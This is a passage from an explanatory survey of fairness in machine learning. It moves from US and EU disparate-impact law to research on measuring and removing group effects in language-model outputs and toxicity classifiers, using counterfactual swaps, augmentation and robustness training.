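American employment law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a company required workers to have a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance.

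A disparate-impact case under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, has three steps. First, the worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would do less harm.

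Disparate treatment corresponds only loosely to the direct effect, and disparate impact only loosely to the other two, because disparate treatment depends on motive. An employer who requires an engineering degree in order to keep women out is guilty of disparate treatment, even though the requirement harms women through the indirect path.

The federal government has been abandoning disparate impact liability since April 2025, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14281. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes the order's aim of eliminating such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules on federally funded programmes in December 2025. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports a similar change for schools in July 2026,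 and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from June, states the new position in the most detail. It concludes that liability for unequal effects alone is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Under its reading, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise. By December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, had approved a rule to rescind its decades-old employee selection guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee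 Selection Guidelines* (2026).

None of this repeals the statute. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that workers can still sue under Title VII and state laws.

The opinion also requires proof that the practice itself, and not "external factors", caused the disparity. It is unclear whether the invented firm's bonus for engineers meets this test. Without the bonus the gap would be $3,000 smaller, so in one sense the bonus causes that part of it. But that part also depends on a shortage of women with engineering degrees, which the firm did not create. The formula gives the size of the indirect effect, but it does not determine whether a court should treat the bonus as the cause.

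The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral-looking change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer who stops a hiring model from using race is probably safe, but one who retrains the model because it selects too few Black applicants may not be.

European Union law keeps both ideas, under the names of direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means to it. This test is harder for employers to meet than a test of rationality. A directive on pay transparency goes further on sex discrimination. It requires larger employers to report their pay gaps, and to review any gap of 5% or more within a category of workers if they cannot justify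 it by objective, gender-neutral criteria. Member states were given until June 2026 to write the directive into national law.

### Effects in the stories that language models write

Plečko used the same formula to compare language models with the population they describe. Ten models with publicly available parameters, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B, wrote short stories about invented people, such as one about a 24-year-old white woman that had to mention her education, her income and whether she smoked marijuana every month. Another language model extracted these details from each story, and Plečko used them to estimate the three effects. The population figures came from three American surveys on drug use, health and income.

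The models first supplied only the outcome for real people in the survey, then the mediators as well, and finally the whole profile. Working in stages helps to locate errors, since a model might give a group the wrong incomes, or the right incomes but the wrong behaviour for people with those incomes.

Of the effects that put women or minorities at a disadvantage in reality, 15% to 44% were larger in the stories than in the survey, depending on the model, and 7% to 44% were reversed. The rest were weaker. In the drug survey, the direct effect made minority respondents 3.8 percentage points less likely than white ones to use marijuana monthly. When Gemma 3 27B supplied the education, income and marijuana use, the direct effect made them 4.3 points more likely to do so.

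Qwen 3.5 27B erred in the opposite direction on diabetes. The direct effect changed from 5.7 points to −1.8 and the indirect effect from 2.7 to −6.3, so minorities in its stories were at lower risk than white people. This error would be dangerous in a medical tool, even though it isn't a negative stereotype.

These results suggest that biased models do not simply reproduce real inequality, although they may well reproduce what people write about it. Models from the same developer were no more alike than chance would predict, and the most similar pair, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, came from different companies. Plečko did not test closed models because of the cost, and the analysis depends on a causal diagram that a person has to specify.

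### Generating text without selected effects

Okanović and colleagues go from measuring these effects to removing them. Their method, Causally Fair Generation, uses five steps to handle a request, such as one for a story about a 40-year-old woman's education, employment and salary.

1. A language model picks out the attributes that the request supplies and the ones it asks for.
2. A statistical model estimates from survey data how the requested attributes are distributed among such people.
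3. The program takes a causal diagram from a library, or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove and which paths to permit. The program adjusts the survey data accordingly, one attribute at a time, while keeping people's ranks. To remove every effect of sex on salary, for example, it would give a woman who earns more than 70% of comparable women the salary that exceeds those of 70% of comparable men.
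5. The program draws a set of values from the adjusted data, and the language model writes a story around them.

The method also covers requests to infer group membership from other attributes. A user might describe a 40-year-old with a bachelor's degree and a salary of $52,000 and ask for the person's sex. Once the program has removed every effect of sex on education, employment and salary, its answer depends only on age.

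They tested the method with Qwen3-4B, Llama 3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4-31B on data from the same three surveys and from an artificial population whose true effects were known. In each dataset they examined one intermediate outcome, such as income, and one final outcome, such as marijuana use. The table gives the average size of the gap or effect in percentage points, before and after removal.

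| What the user removed | Intermediate outcome, before | After | Final outcome, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 5.59 | 0.75 | 6.82 | 1.32 |
| Indirect effect | 3.33 | 1.04 | 2.62 | 0.97 |
| Spurious effect | 0.76 | 0.09 | 2.98 | 0.08 |
| All three (total gap) | 8.65 | 0.64 | 6.56 | 0.54 |

The parts add up to more than the total because the averages don't account for whether an effect widens or narrows a gap. In both sets of outcomes, the direct effect was the largest and more than twice the size of the spurious one, which supports the point that a purely non-causal definition of bias would miss the direct effect. When the user allowed the path through education, the salary gap in the artificial population fell from 9.27 points to 4.15, and most of the remaining gap came through that path.

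The program decides the salary before the language model writes anything, which makes the reductions less surprising. The experiment mainly tests whether the adjustment worked and whether the model copied the values correctly, which it did at least 98.7% of the time. The language model itself is no fairer than before and could still describe a woman and a man with identical salaries in stereotyped ways.

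However, the stories matched the real gaps in final outcomes more closely when the program, rather than the language model, chose the values. Before removing anything, Okanović and colleagues found that Llama 3-8B was off by 4.1 points on average with an ordinary prompt and by 12.4 points when the prompt included the real probabilities. The error was 0.6 points when the program chose the values.

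The method needs survey data that represent the relevant population, and few requests to a language model come with such data. It also needs a correct causal diagram. Finally, it keeps or removes the influence of all background factors together, so a user cannot remove the influence of region while keeping that of age.

### Whether race or gender can be a cause

Calculating the direct effect requires saying what a man would earn if he were a woman but his education and everything else in the diagram stayed the same. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) objects that race cannot be switched in this way because it is a social position, consisting partly of how institutions and other people treat those who occupy it. If all of that were held fixed, nothing recognisable as race would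 be left to change.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) extended the objection to causal diagrams in machine learning. An arrow from sex to another variable implies that the two are separate and that one produces the other. They argue that some of these relationships are constitutive, not causal. For example, a woman who has a child is a mother by definition, so having the child does not cause her to be one. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that researchers have to say what they think a social category is before they can say what would have happened if someone had belonged to a different one.

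The objection affects the estimate of the direct effect. Suppose $1,500 of the $4,000 deduction at the invented firm arises because everyone expects women to organise meetings and leaving parties, which leaves them less time for work that earns a raise. Salary records cannot establish whether the direct effect is $2,500 or $4,000. An analyst will report $2,500 if they treat the expectation as a mediator, and $4,000 if they consider it part of what it is to be a woman at this firm.

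One reply, which Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011, is to study the effect of the race an employer perceives instead of a person's actual race. Experiments with invented job applications already worked that way. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers in Boston and Chicago résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with typically white names got about 50% more calls than those with typically Black names. The experiment could change the name on a résumé without changing anyone's race. The approach suits text classifiers well, since an identity term is just as easy to change. But Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies here too, because choosing names that signal race, and deciding that two résumés are otherwise equivalent, already requires a view of what race means to employers.

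VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) suggest changing the mediators instead. At the invented firm, the gap would narrow by $3,000 if as many women as men had engineering degrees. Estimating this does not require anyone to imagine a man as a woman. The drawback is that the remaining $6,000 is no longer an effect of sex, only a difference that education does not explain.

The dispute affects only some uses of Causally Fair Generation. When a user removes every effect of sex on the other attributes, the method guarantees that men and women with the same background factors have the same distribution of education, employment and salary. Anyone can check this in the output without a theory of gender. A user who removes only the direct effect, or who permits the path through education, relies on the division that the critics reject.

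## Changing identity words in tests and training data

A text classifier takes only words as input, so researchers can test one by swapping identity words, without settling what it would mean to change a person's race. If a classifier gives "Some people are gay" a high toxicity score and "Some people are straight" a low one, the difference is due to the one word that changed.

Researchers change identity words in tests to see how much a model's scores depend on them, and in training data to reduce that dependence. Both uses rely on the second step of the argument, that researchers can isolate the unwanted association in text.

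### Edits that keep the label and edits that reverse it

In this research, "counterfactual" refers to two kinds of edit. A swap replaces one identity term with another and keeps the label. A label-reversing edit changes what the text says, so that a negative review becomes positive or a hateful post becomes harmless.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and three stars to eight in a review of a sports film. With both versions in the training data, reviews of sports films are equally often positive and negative. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of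 rewritten ones. After training on both kinds, it classified 81.7% of the original reviews and 92.0% of the rewritten ones correctly.

Each rewritten review cost $0.65 and took about five minutes. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) automated the process by replacing opinion words with antonyms. For example, a review that said a free book sounded boring would now say it sounded interesting, so that "free" no longer predicts a bad review.

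The two kinds of edit affect an identity term differently. Suppose a training set has 100 comments with "gay", 60 of them toxic, and 100 with "straight", 10 of them toxic. An editor then adds one edited copy of each comment.

| Training data | Toxic share with "gay" | Toxic share with "straight" |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 60% | 10% |
| Plus swapped copies with the same labels | 35% | 35% |
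| Plus rewritten copies with the opposite labels | 50% | 50% |

Either way, "gay" is no longer a stronger sign of toxicity than "straight". But if 10% of the other comments in the dataset are toxic, both words still predict toxicity after the swaps, and "straight" predicts it more strongly than before. Rewriting the comments about gay and straight people has the same drawback unless the editor also rewrites the rest of the dataset, which would make 50% of the comments on every other topic toxic too.

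### Masking, swapped copies and a penalty

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned swaps into a formal requirement. For a text x, a classifier f should satisfy

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text x′ that results from swapping identity terms in x, where ε is a small tolerance. They measured failure by the average difference in score, here called the swap gap. Their ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02, a gap of 0.96 for that pair.

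They compared three remedies. Masking replaces every identity term on a list with the same placeholder, so the scores have to be identical. Augmentation adds swapped copies to the training data with the original labels. The last remedy, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty to the loss whenever a text and its swapped copy get different scores:

total loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|

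J is the ordinary loss, g is the raw score before σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and E is an average over the possible swaps. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. For the pair above, the raw scores are about 3.9 and −3.9. "Some people are gay" is harmless, so the ordinary loss on it is about 3.9, and with λ = 1 the penalty adds 7.8. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the first score or raising the second, and only the ordinary loss favors lowering the first.

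Garg and colleagues trained their classifiers on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested them on comments from another forum. They used 35 of 50 identity terms in training and held back the other 15. The swap gaps in the table are for harmless comments of at most ten words. The last two columns give the average difference between identity terms in false positive and true positive rates.

| Method | Swap gap, training terms | Swap gap, held-back terms | False positive difference | True positive difference |
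|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Masking and the stronger penalties nearly closed the swap gap for the training terms. They also halved the differences in false positive rates, which is good evidence for the argument for harmless comments. But they widened the differences in true positive rates by about a quarter to two fifths, so protection from abuse became less equal. The weakest penalty slightly reduced the differences in both rates but left half of the swap gap.

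Augmentation did surprisingly little, and on harmless sentences built from templates it raised the swap gap from 0.180 to 0.226. One likely reason is that its loss doesn't compare a text with its swapped copy, so the model can get both labels roughly right while giving the two texts rather different scores.

Equal scores are not necessarily low, as a few of Garg and colleagues' examples show. The table gives the toxicity scores of four sentences that begin "Some people are" and end with different identity terms.

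| Method | "gay" | "straight" | "Muslim" | "Jewish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Masking | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The masked classifier meets the requirement perfectly, but a website that removes everything scored above 0.5 would now remove all four sentences. The placeholder seems to have picked up the combined association with toxicity of the words it replaced, much as "straight" did in the invented training set. A swap test cannot detect this because it compares identity terms only with each other, so anyone who uses a swap test also needs to check the false positive rate.

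### Swaps that change the correct label

Swapping one identity word for another can change the right answer. For example, "That's so gay" uses "gay" as an insult, but replacing it with "straight" removes the insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric.

Suppose that annotators mark "That's so gay" toxic and "That's so straight" harmless. A model that satisfies the swap requirement exactly has to give both sentences the same score s. Its loss on the pair is −ln s − ln(1 − s), which is smallest at s = 0.5, a score of complete uncertainty, even though people find both sentences easy to judge. Whatever threshold the website chooses, it will either remove both sentences or keep both, and one of those decisions will be wrong. Augmentation causes a similar problem because it adds a harmless copy of "That's so gay" and a toxic copy of "That's so straight", so each sentence appears in the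 training data with both labels.

To see how much asymmetric swaps mattered, Garg and colleagues compared the ordinary classifier with the most strongly penalised one on toxic comments containing identity terms. The penalised classifier missed 83 that the ordinary one caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary one missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric swap, compared with none of the 20. So asymmetry accounts for about a third of the new misses. The penalty may have caused the other 56 by making the classifier less likely to score any comment with an identity term as toxic.

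Applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where a swap seldom turns the text into an attack, still affects how the model scores toxic ones. When Garg and colleagues did this with λ = 1, the swap gap on toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The network represents each word as a list of numbers that it uses in every comment, and the penalty makes the lists for different identity terms nearly identical. The network therefore cannot keep "gay" and "straight" apart in insults either. Some swaps also turn harmless comments into attacks, as when "Black power" becomes "white power".

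Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, tried to filter out the bad swaps. One of their examples is a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries, with an obscenity attached. With "Hispanics" in place of "Mexicans" it is still hate speech, but with "women" it hardly makes sense. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate the probability P of each sentence, and kept a swap only if

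P(x′) ≥ P(x)

The penalty then applied only to the swaps that passed. On posts from the social network Gab, the filtered penalty matched an ordinary classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and misses, at 73.3. Garg and colleagues' method, which uses every swap on harmless posts, reduced it to 70.0. The standard deviation of false positive rates across groups was 6.6 points with the ordinary classifier, 7.7 with unfiltered swaps and 2.4 with the filter. Results were similar on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

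The filter is less convincing on individual swaps. When three of the researchers chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence's hatefulness and likelihood, their choices matched the filter's 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The filter also depends on GPT-2's stereotypes, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues intended. GPT-2 tends to assign a lower probability to a sentence about terrorism when it mentions a group other than Muslims or Arabs. This helps with hateful posts, but it could also make the filter reject swaps for a harmless report of a mosque condemning terrorism. A biased classifier may be especially likely to misclassify such a report.

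### Names, grammar and missing words

Names also carry information about groups, but they are harder to swap without changing a sentence's meaning. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, found that a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. They then replaced pronouns in 4,000 real comments with the names of controversial public figures. The highest and lowest scores for the same comment differed by 0.10 to 0.12 on average. They roughly estimated that 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label because of the name, depending on the threshold. But a famous name also has a meaning, so "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should not get the same score.

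First names can indicate gender, race and age together, so *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that judge how urgently emergency patients need care, separates these effects. One edit changes the gender word but keeps the name, so that Keisha, a 59-year-old woman, becomes Keisha, a 59-year-old man. This isolates the gender word but makes the patient unusual. Another edit changes Keisha to Aaliyah, which keeps both gender and race. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness tests for generative models, points out that such models also infer a person's group from hobbies.

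Grammar also makes identity words harder to swap. English "her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "her book". In Spanish, making "el enfermero cansado" (the tired male nurse) feminine means changing the article, noun and adjective, to give "la enfermera cansada". Kaushik and colleagues mention a method for Spanish and Hebrew that identifies which other words must change to agree with the noun.

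Even in English, one substitution may not be enough. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church". Changing only the first word can produce "Jews go to church", but the natural counterpart is "Jews go to temple". *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* changes several terms together and notes that earlier methods had mostly used short texts or texts with a single term.

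All of these methods require developers to list the words to change. On the terms Garg and colleagues held back, masking reduced the gap only from 0.091 to 0.090, and the strongest penalty reduced it only to 0.076. A classifier can therefore pass a swap test on the words its developers listed and be about as biased as before on the rest. *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (2022) uses longer lists to address this. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) instead gives a language model a definition of a social group and asks it to find and replace the terms. This removes the need for a list, but someone has to check the model's output.

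### Label-reversing edits in sexism and hate speech detection

Swapping identity terms teaches a classifier to ignore them, but edits that reverse a post's label can teach it to rely on them. For example, deleting "female" is the smallest edit that makes the post "I don't want a female boss" harmless. The two versions differ only in that word, so a classifier trained on both learns that "female" makes a post sexist.

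In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) compared classifiers trained on original posts alone with classifiers trained on a mixture of original posts and human-written edits that reversed the label. One test set contained posts from other datasets with gender or identity words, some harmful and some not. The other was HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short cases designed to expose weaknesses in hate speech detectors. They used logistic regression, the simple weighted sum described in the first section, and BERT, a neural language model that Google released in 2018.

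| Test | Model | Harmless posts flagged, original data | With edits | Harmful posts missed, original data | With edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, identity posts | BERT | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, identity posts | Logistic regression | 12% | 31% | 93% | 53% |
| Sexism, identity posts | BERT | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, identity posts | Logistic regression | 19% | 29% | 71% | 56% |
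| Hate speech, HateCheck | BERT | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 45% | 50% | 47% | 28% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | BERT | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 32% | 60% | 65% | 32% |

The edits improved the F1 score in all eight rows but increased false positives in seven. This is the clearest evidence that a more robust classifier is not necessarily fairer. For sexism, BERT's false positives more than doubled on ordinary posts that contain gender words, including women's own accounts of sexism.

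In six of the seven table rows where false positives rose, the share of harmful posts caught rose by more, so the edits may partly have made the classifiers more likely to flag any post. Raising the threshold for flagging could undo some of that effect. Sen and colleagues also did not compare these false positive rates with the rates for posts that have no identity words, so the table does not show that the gap between groups grew.

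The type of edit seems to matter. When Sen and colleagues trained BERT only on edits that changed gender or identity words, it produced the most false positives on HateCheck for both tasks. Mixing these with other edits, such as inserting a negation, reduced the bias without lowering F1. The type of edit may also explain the one row where false positives fell, because about 55% of the edits to hate speech there changed words that express feeling. The resulting classifier stopped flagging sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims".

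### Why the edits do not cover enough

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how a correct edit can still do harm. In their example from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the first sentence describes two children eating pizza, and the second, "The two children near the lady are eating something", follows from it. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence, so it no longer follows. Every other word occurs once with each label, so a simple classifier trained on this pair would give those words no weight. Yet "two" also matters, because changing it to "three" would have reversed the label too.

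In their linear model, a label y is 1 or −1, and a text has reliable features with average value yμᵣ and spurious features with average value yμₛ. A complete edit shifts all the reliable features by −2yμᵣ, to their average value for the opposite label, and leaves the spurious ones unchanged. The spurious features then occur equally often with both labels, so training gives them a weight of zero. But if the editor changes only some of the reliable features, the rest also occur equally often with both labels and lose their weight too.

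The loss from editing can outweigh the gain. Suppose that μᵣ and μₛ both have length 1, that all features are equally noisy, and that the edited features make up a quarter of the squared length of μᵣ. Once the spurious features stop correlating with the label, the mean squared difference from an ideal model's predictions is 0.30 for the model trained with edits and 0.17 for one trained without them.

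Real edits gave similar results. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained variant of BERT, on 700 SNLI examples and 700 edits that only inserted words. It was 79.3% accurate on other insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. On edits that added or removed a negation, it was 55.0% accurate, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on ordinary data. Accuracy on a separate dataset improved as they included more types of edit.

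The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. The crowd workers often inserted "not" to produce a contradiction, so negation predicted contradiction better than in the original data. On test examples where a negation did not indicate a contradiction, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise found that edits helped no more than the same number of new examples. Habitually deleting "female" from sexist posts creates a similar shortcut, but one that affects people.

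### Edits written by language models

Language models can write edits far more cheaply than crowd workers, and in principle with more variety, but early attempts often failed to reverse the label. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with those from ChatGPT and two smaller systems. Classifiers trained on the human edits did best on unfamiliar hate speech data, closely followed by those trained on ChatGPT's. Polyjuice, one of the smaller systems, turned a sexist remark about female engineering teachers into an ungrammatical one about "female managers teachers" that was just as sexist.

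*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to break a text into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "their burger, feels, incredibly fresh". Several classifiers then vote on which words determine the label. The language model rewrites the triples containing those words so that the label reverses, replaces gender words, and composes a new text. Jin and colleagues tested the method on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which measure how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than an alternative. BERT with extra training on film reviews scored 58.6 and 59.7, where 50 is ideal, and adding the edited reviews lowered the scores to 51.4 and 52.0. These tests don't measure a classifier's error rates when it makes decisions about people.

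Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly check the accuracy of the rewriting, and that their list of gender words covers only men and women. One of their examples shows why checking matters. The original has a woman talking to her boyfriend on the phone, and the edited version has a man talking to his boyfriend, which changes the speaker's apparent sexual orientation as well as the speaker's gender. Writing "girlfriend" would have avoided that but changed the partner's gender too, so no edit to this sentence can change the speaker's gender alone.

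Researchers in 2026 have begun to check such edits, but they do not all define validity the same way. *iFlip* (2026) counts an edit as valid if the classifier's prediction changes, which does not show whether the correct label changed. In *LIBERTy* (2026), people rated whether the same person could have written the edited text in a parallel world, and the average rating was 4.44 out of 5. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), GPT-4o removes a suspicious pattern from a text, a program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model confirms that the meaning is preserved. Human auditors found that 94 of 100 edits kept the correct label, including 49 of 50 from Civil Comments. This is encouraging for edits that only need to keep the label, but it does not establish that nothing else about the text changed.

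### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

Any edit can change a model's output, even one that preserves the meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased a sentence in each question, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, so the 14.9% figure alone is not strong evidence of gender bias.

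Yang and colleagues propose judging each swap against paraphrases that alter about the same number of words. They used two Llama models to repeat an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 comparisons stood out from the paraphrases, and all five concerned colourful language. The method can detect a real effect, because swapping the gender words and then asking whether the patient was male changed the answer in 87% to 96% of cases. But the medical datasets were small and a paraphrase can shift the meaning slightly, so they do not treat a null result as proof that a model is unaffected by gender.

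Yang and colleagues still found gender bias when they asked two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family whether each biography in Bias in Bios described a professor or a nurse. Changing the gender words to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 38% in an evenly balanced case. But few cases were close to balanced, and for the larger model the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. A test that counted changed answers would therefore have made a consistent bias look negligible.

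## Training classifiers to ignore unstable or irrelevant features

A developer can change the training objective instead of editing texts. Researchers have tried four main ways, each needing different information: a list of spurious features, sets of interchangeable words, data from several environments, or a group label for every training example. All four are relevant to the third step of the argument, that training can remove a model's dependence on a spurious association. In some of the experiments, researchers also measured whether the resulting models treated groups more equally.

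### Penalties on features marked as spurious

The most direct method works on a classifier's weights. Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, had two annotators mark some features as causal, meaning that they would help to decide the label if everything else stayed the same, and others as spurious. They then trained logistic regression to minimise

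total loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ₁ (mean w² of causal features) + λ₂ (mean w² of spurious features) + λ₃ (mean w² of all other features)

J is the ordinary loss and w is a feature's weight. Developers often penalise large weights to stop a model from memorising its training data, usually at the same rate for every feature. Here, a high penalty rate λ₂ means that "Spielberg" gets a large weight only if this lowers the ordinary loss by more than it adds in penalties. In one example, the weight of "Spielberg" fell from 0.874 to 0.290, while that of "interesting" rose from 0.576 to 0.712.

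Wang and colleagues tested the method on film and book reviews, and on copies that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. The table shows the share of reviews that each classifier labeled correctly.

| Features penalised | Film reviews | Edited film reviews | Book reviews | Edited book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, at the same rate | 84.5% | 56.7% | 85.3% | 41.2% |
| Only those marked spurious | 83.8% | 63.4% | 85.7% | 54.5% |
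| All except those marked causal | 84.3% | 70.0% | 85.5% | 64.1% |

Penalising only the spurious words gave about half of the possible improvement on edited film reviews. The rest came from also penalising every word not marked as causal, so knowing which words to trust helped at least as much as knowing which to ignore. This approach is harder to apply to toxicity detection, because a developer could list insults as the causal words, but a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries may not contain any.

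Despite the paper's title, its fairness test used tabular data rather than text: about 65,300 records of applicants to 25 American law schools, with columns for test scores, grades, gender and race. Among admitted applicants, the ordinary classifier predicted admission at rates that differed by 10.2 percentage points between men and women. A heavy penalty on gender reduced the gap to 2.3 points, while accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 79.5%.

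Most of the gap therefore seems to have come from the gender column itself, which is the easiest case. In a biography, pronouns, names, hobbies and many other details can indicate gender, and someone has to mark them all. Wang and colleagues left toxicity classification for future work. They also did not apply a special penalty to race, so that they could compare their results on gender with earlier results.

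### Guaranteeing the same prediction for every substitution

Unlike a penalty, which only makes a word less influential, certified robustness provides a guarantee about a particular text. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each word in a text a set of allowed replacements, mostly near-synonyms, and trained models to predict the right label for every combination. The median film review in their data has 10³¹ combinations, too many to test, so the method calculates how far the score could move.

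The calculation is easy for a weighted sum. Suppose a classifier adds a constant of −0.3 to the weights of the words in a text and flags the text if the sum is above zero. In "The waiter was rude", "waiter" has a weight of 0.1 and its replacement "waitress" 0.6, while "rude" has 1.0 and its replacement "impolite" 0.8. The other words have no weight. The lowest possible sum is −0.3 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.6, so the classifier flags all four versions. If "waiter" had a weight of −0.9, the lowest sum would be −0.4 and the highest would be −0.3 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.3, so the label would depend on the choice of words.

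Neural networks represent each word as a list of numbers, so the method, called interval bound propagation, starts with the lowest and highest value of each number across a word's replacements. From these it works out the lowest and highest possible outputs of the first layer, then of the second, and so on to an upper bound u on the loss. Training minimises

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × u

where κ starts at 0 and rises gradually. On film reviews, models trained this way got 75% right even when an attacker chose the replacements. Ordinary models got 8%, and models trained on extra texts with random replacements got 35%.

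The bounds are loose because they allow combinations of numbers that no real word has, and they get looser with each layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they become too loose to use for BERT. SAFER, an alternative that works with any model, replaces words at random many times and checks whether the right label leads by enough to guarantee the result. In the same paper's comparison, SAFER gained some robustness only with a drop in accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%.

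### Word substitution and unequal errors

Pruksachatkun and colleagues tested whether this kind of training also makes errors more equal across groups. They used interval bounds for a small neural network and SAFER for BERT. On Jigsaw, they compared groups defined by gender and sexual orientation. Their equalized odds score sums how far each group's false positive and true positive rates are from the overall rates, so zero is ideal. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one.

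| Model | AUC | False positive part | True positive part | Equalized odds score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 0.957 | 0.197 | 0.311 | 0.508 |
| With interval bounds | 0.913 | 0.005 | 0.179 | 0.184 |
| With interval bounds and gender swaps | 0.947 | 0.062 | 0.175 | 0.237 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 0.914 | 0.290 | 0.263 | 0.553 |
| With SAFER | 0.918 | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.286 |
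| With SAFER and gender swaps | 0.968 | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.347 |

Robustness training cut the score by 64% in the small network and by 48% in BERT. Three methods designed to reduce bias barely changed it in the small network, with scores between 0.491 and 0.525.

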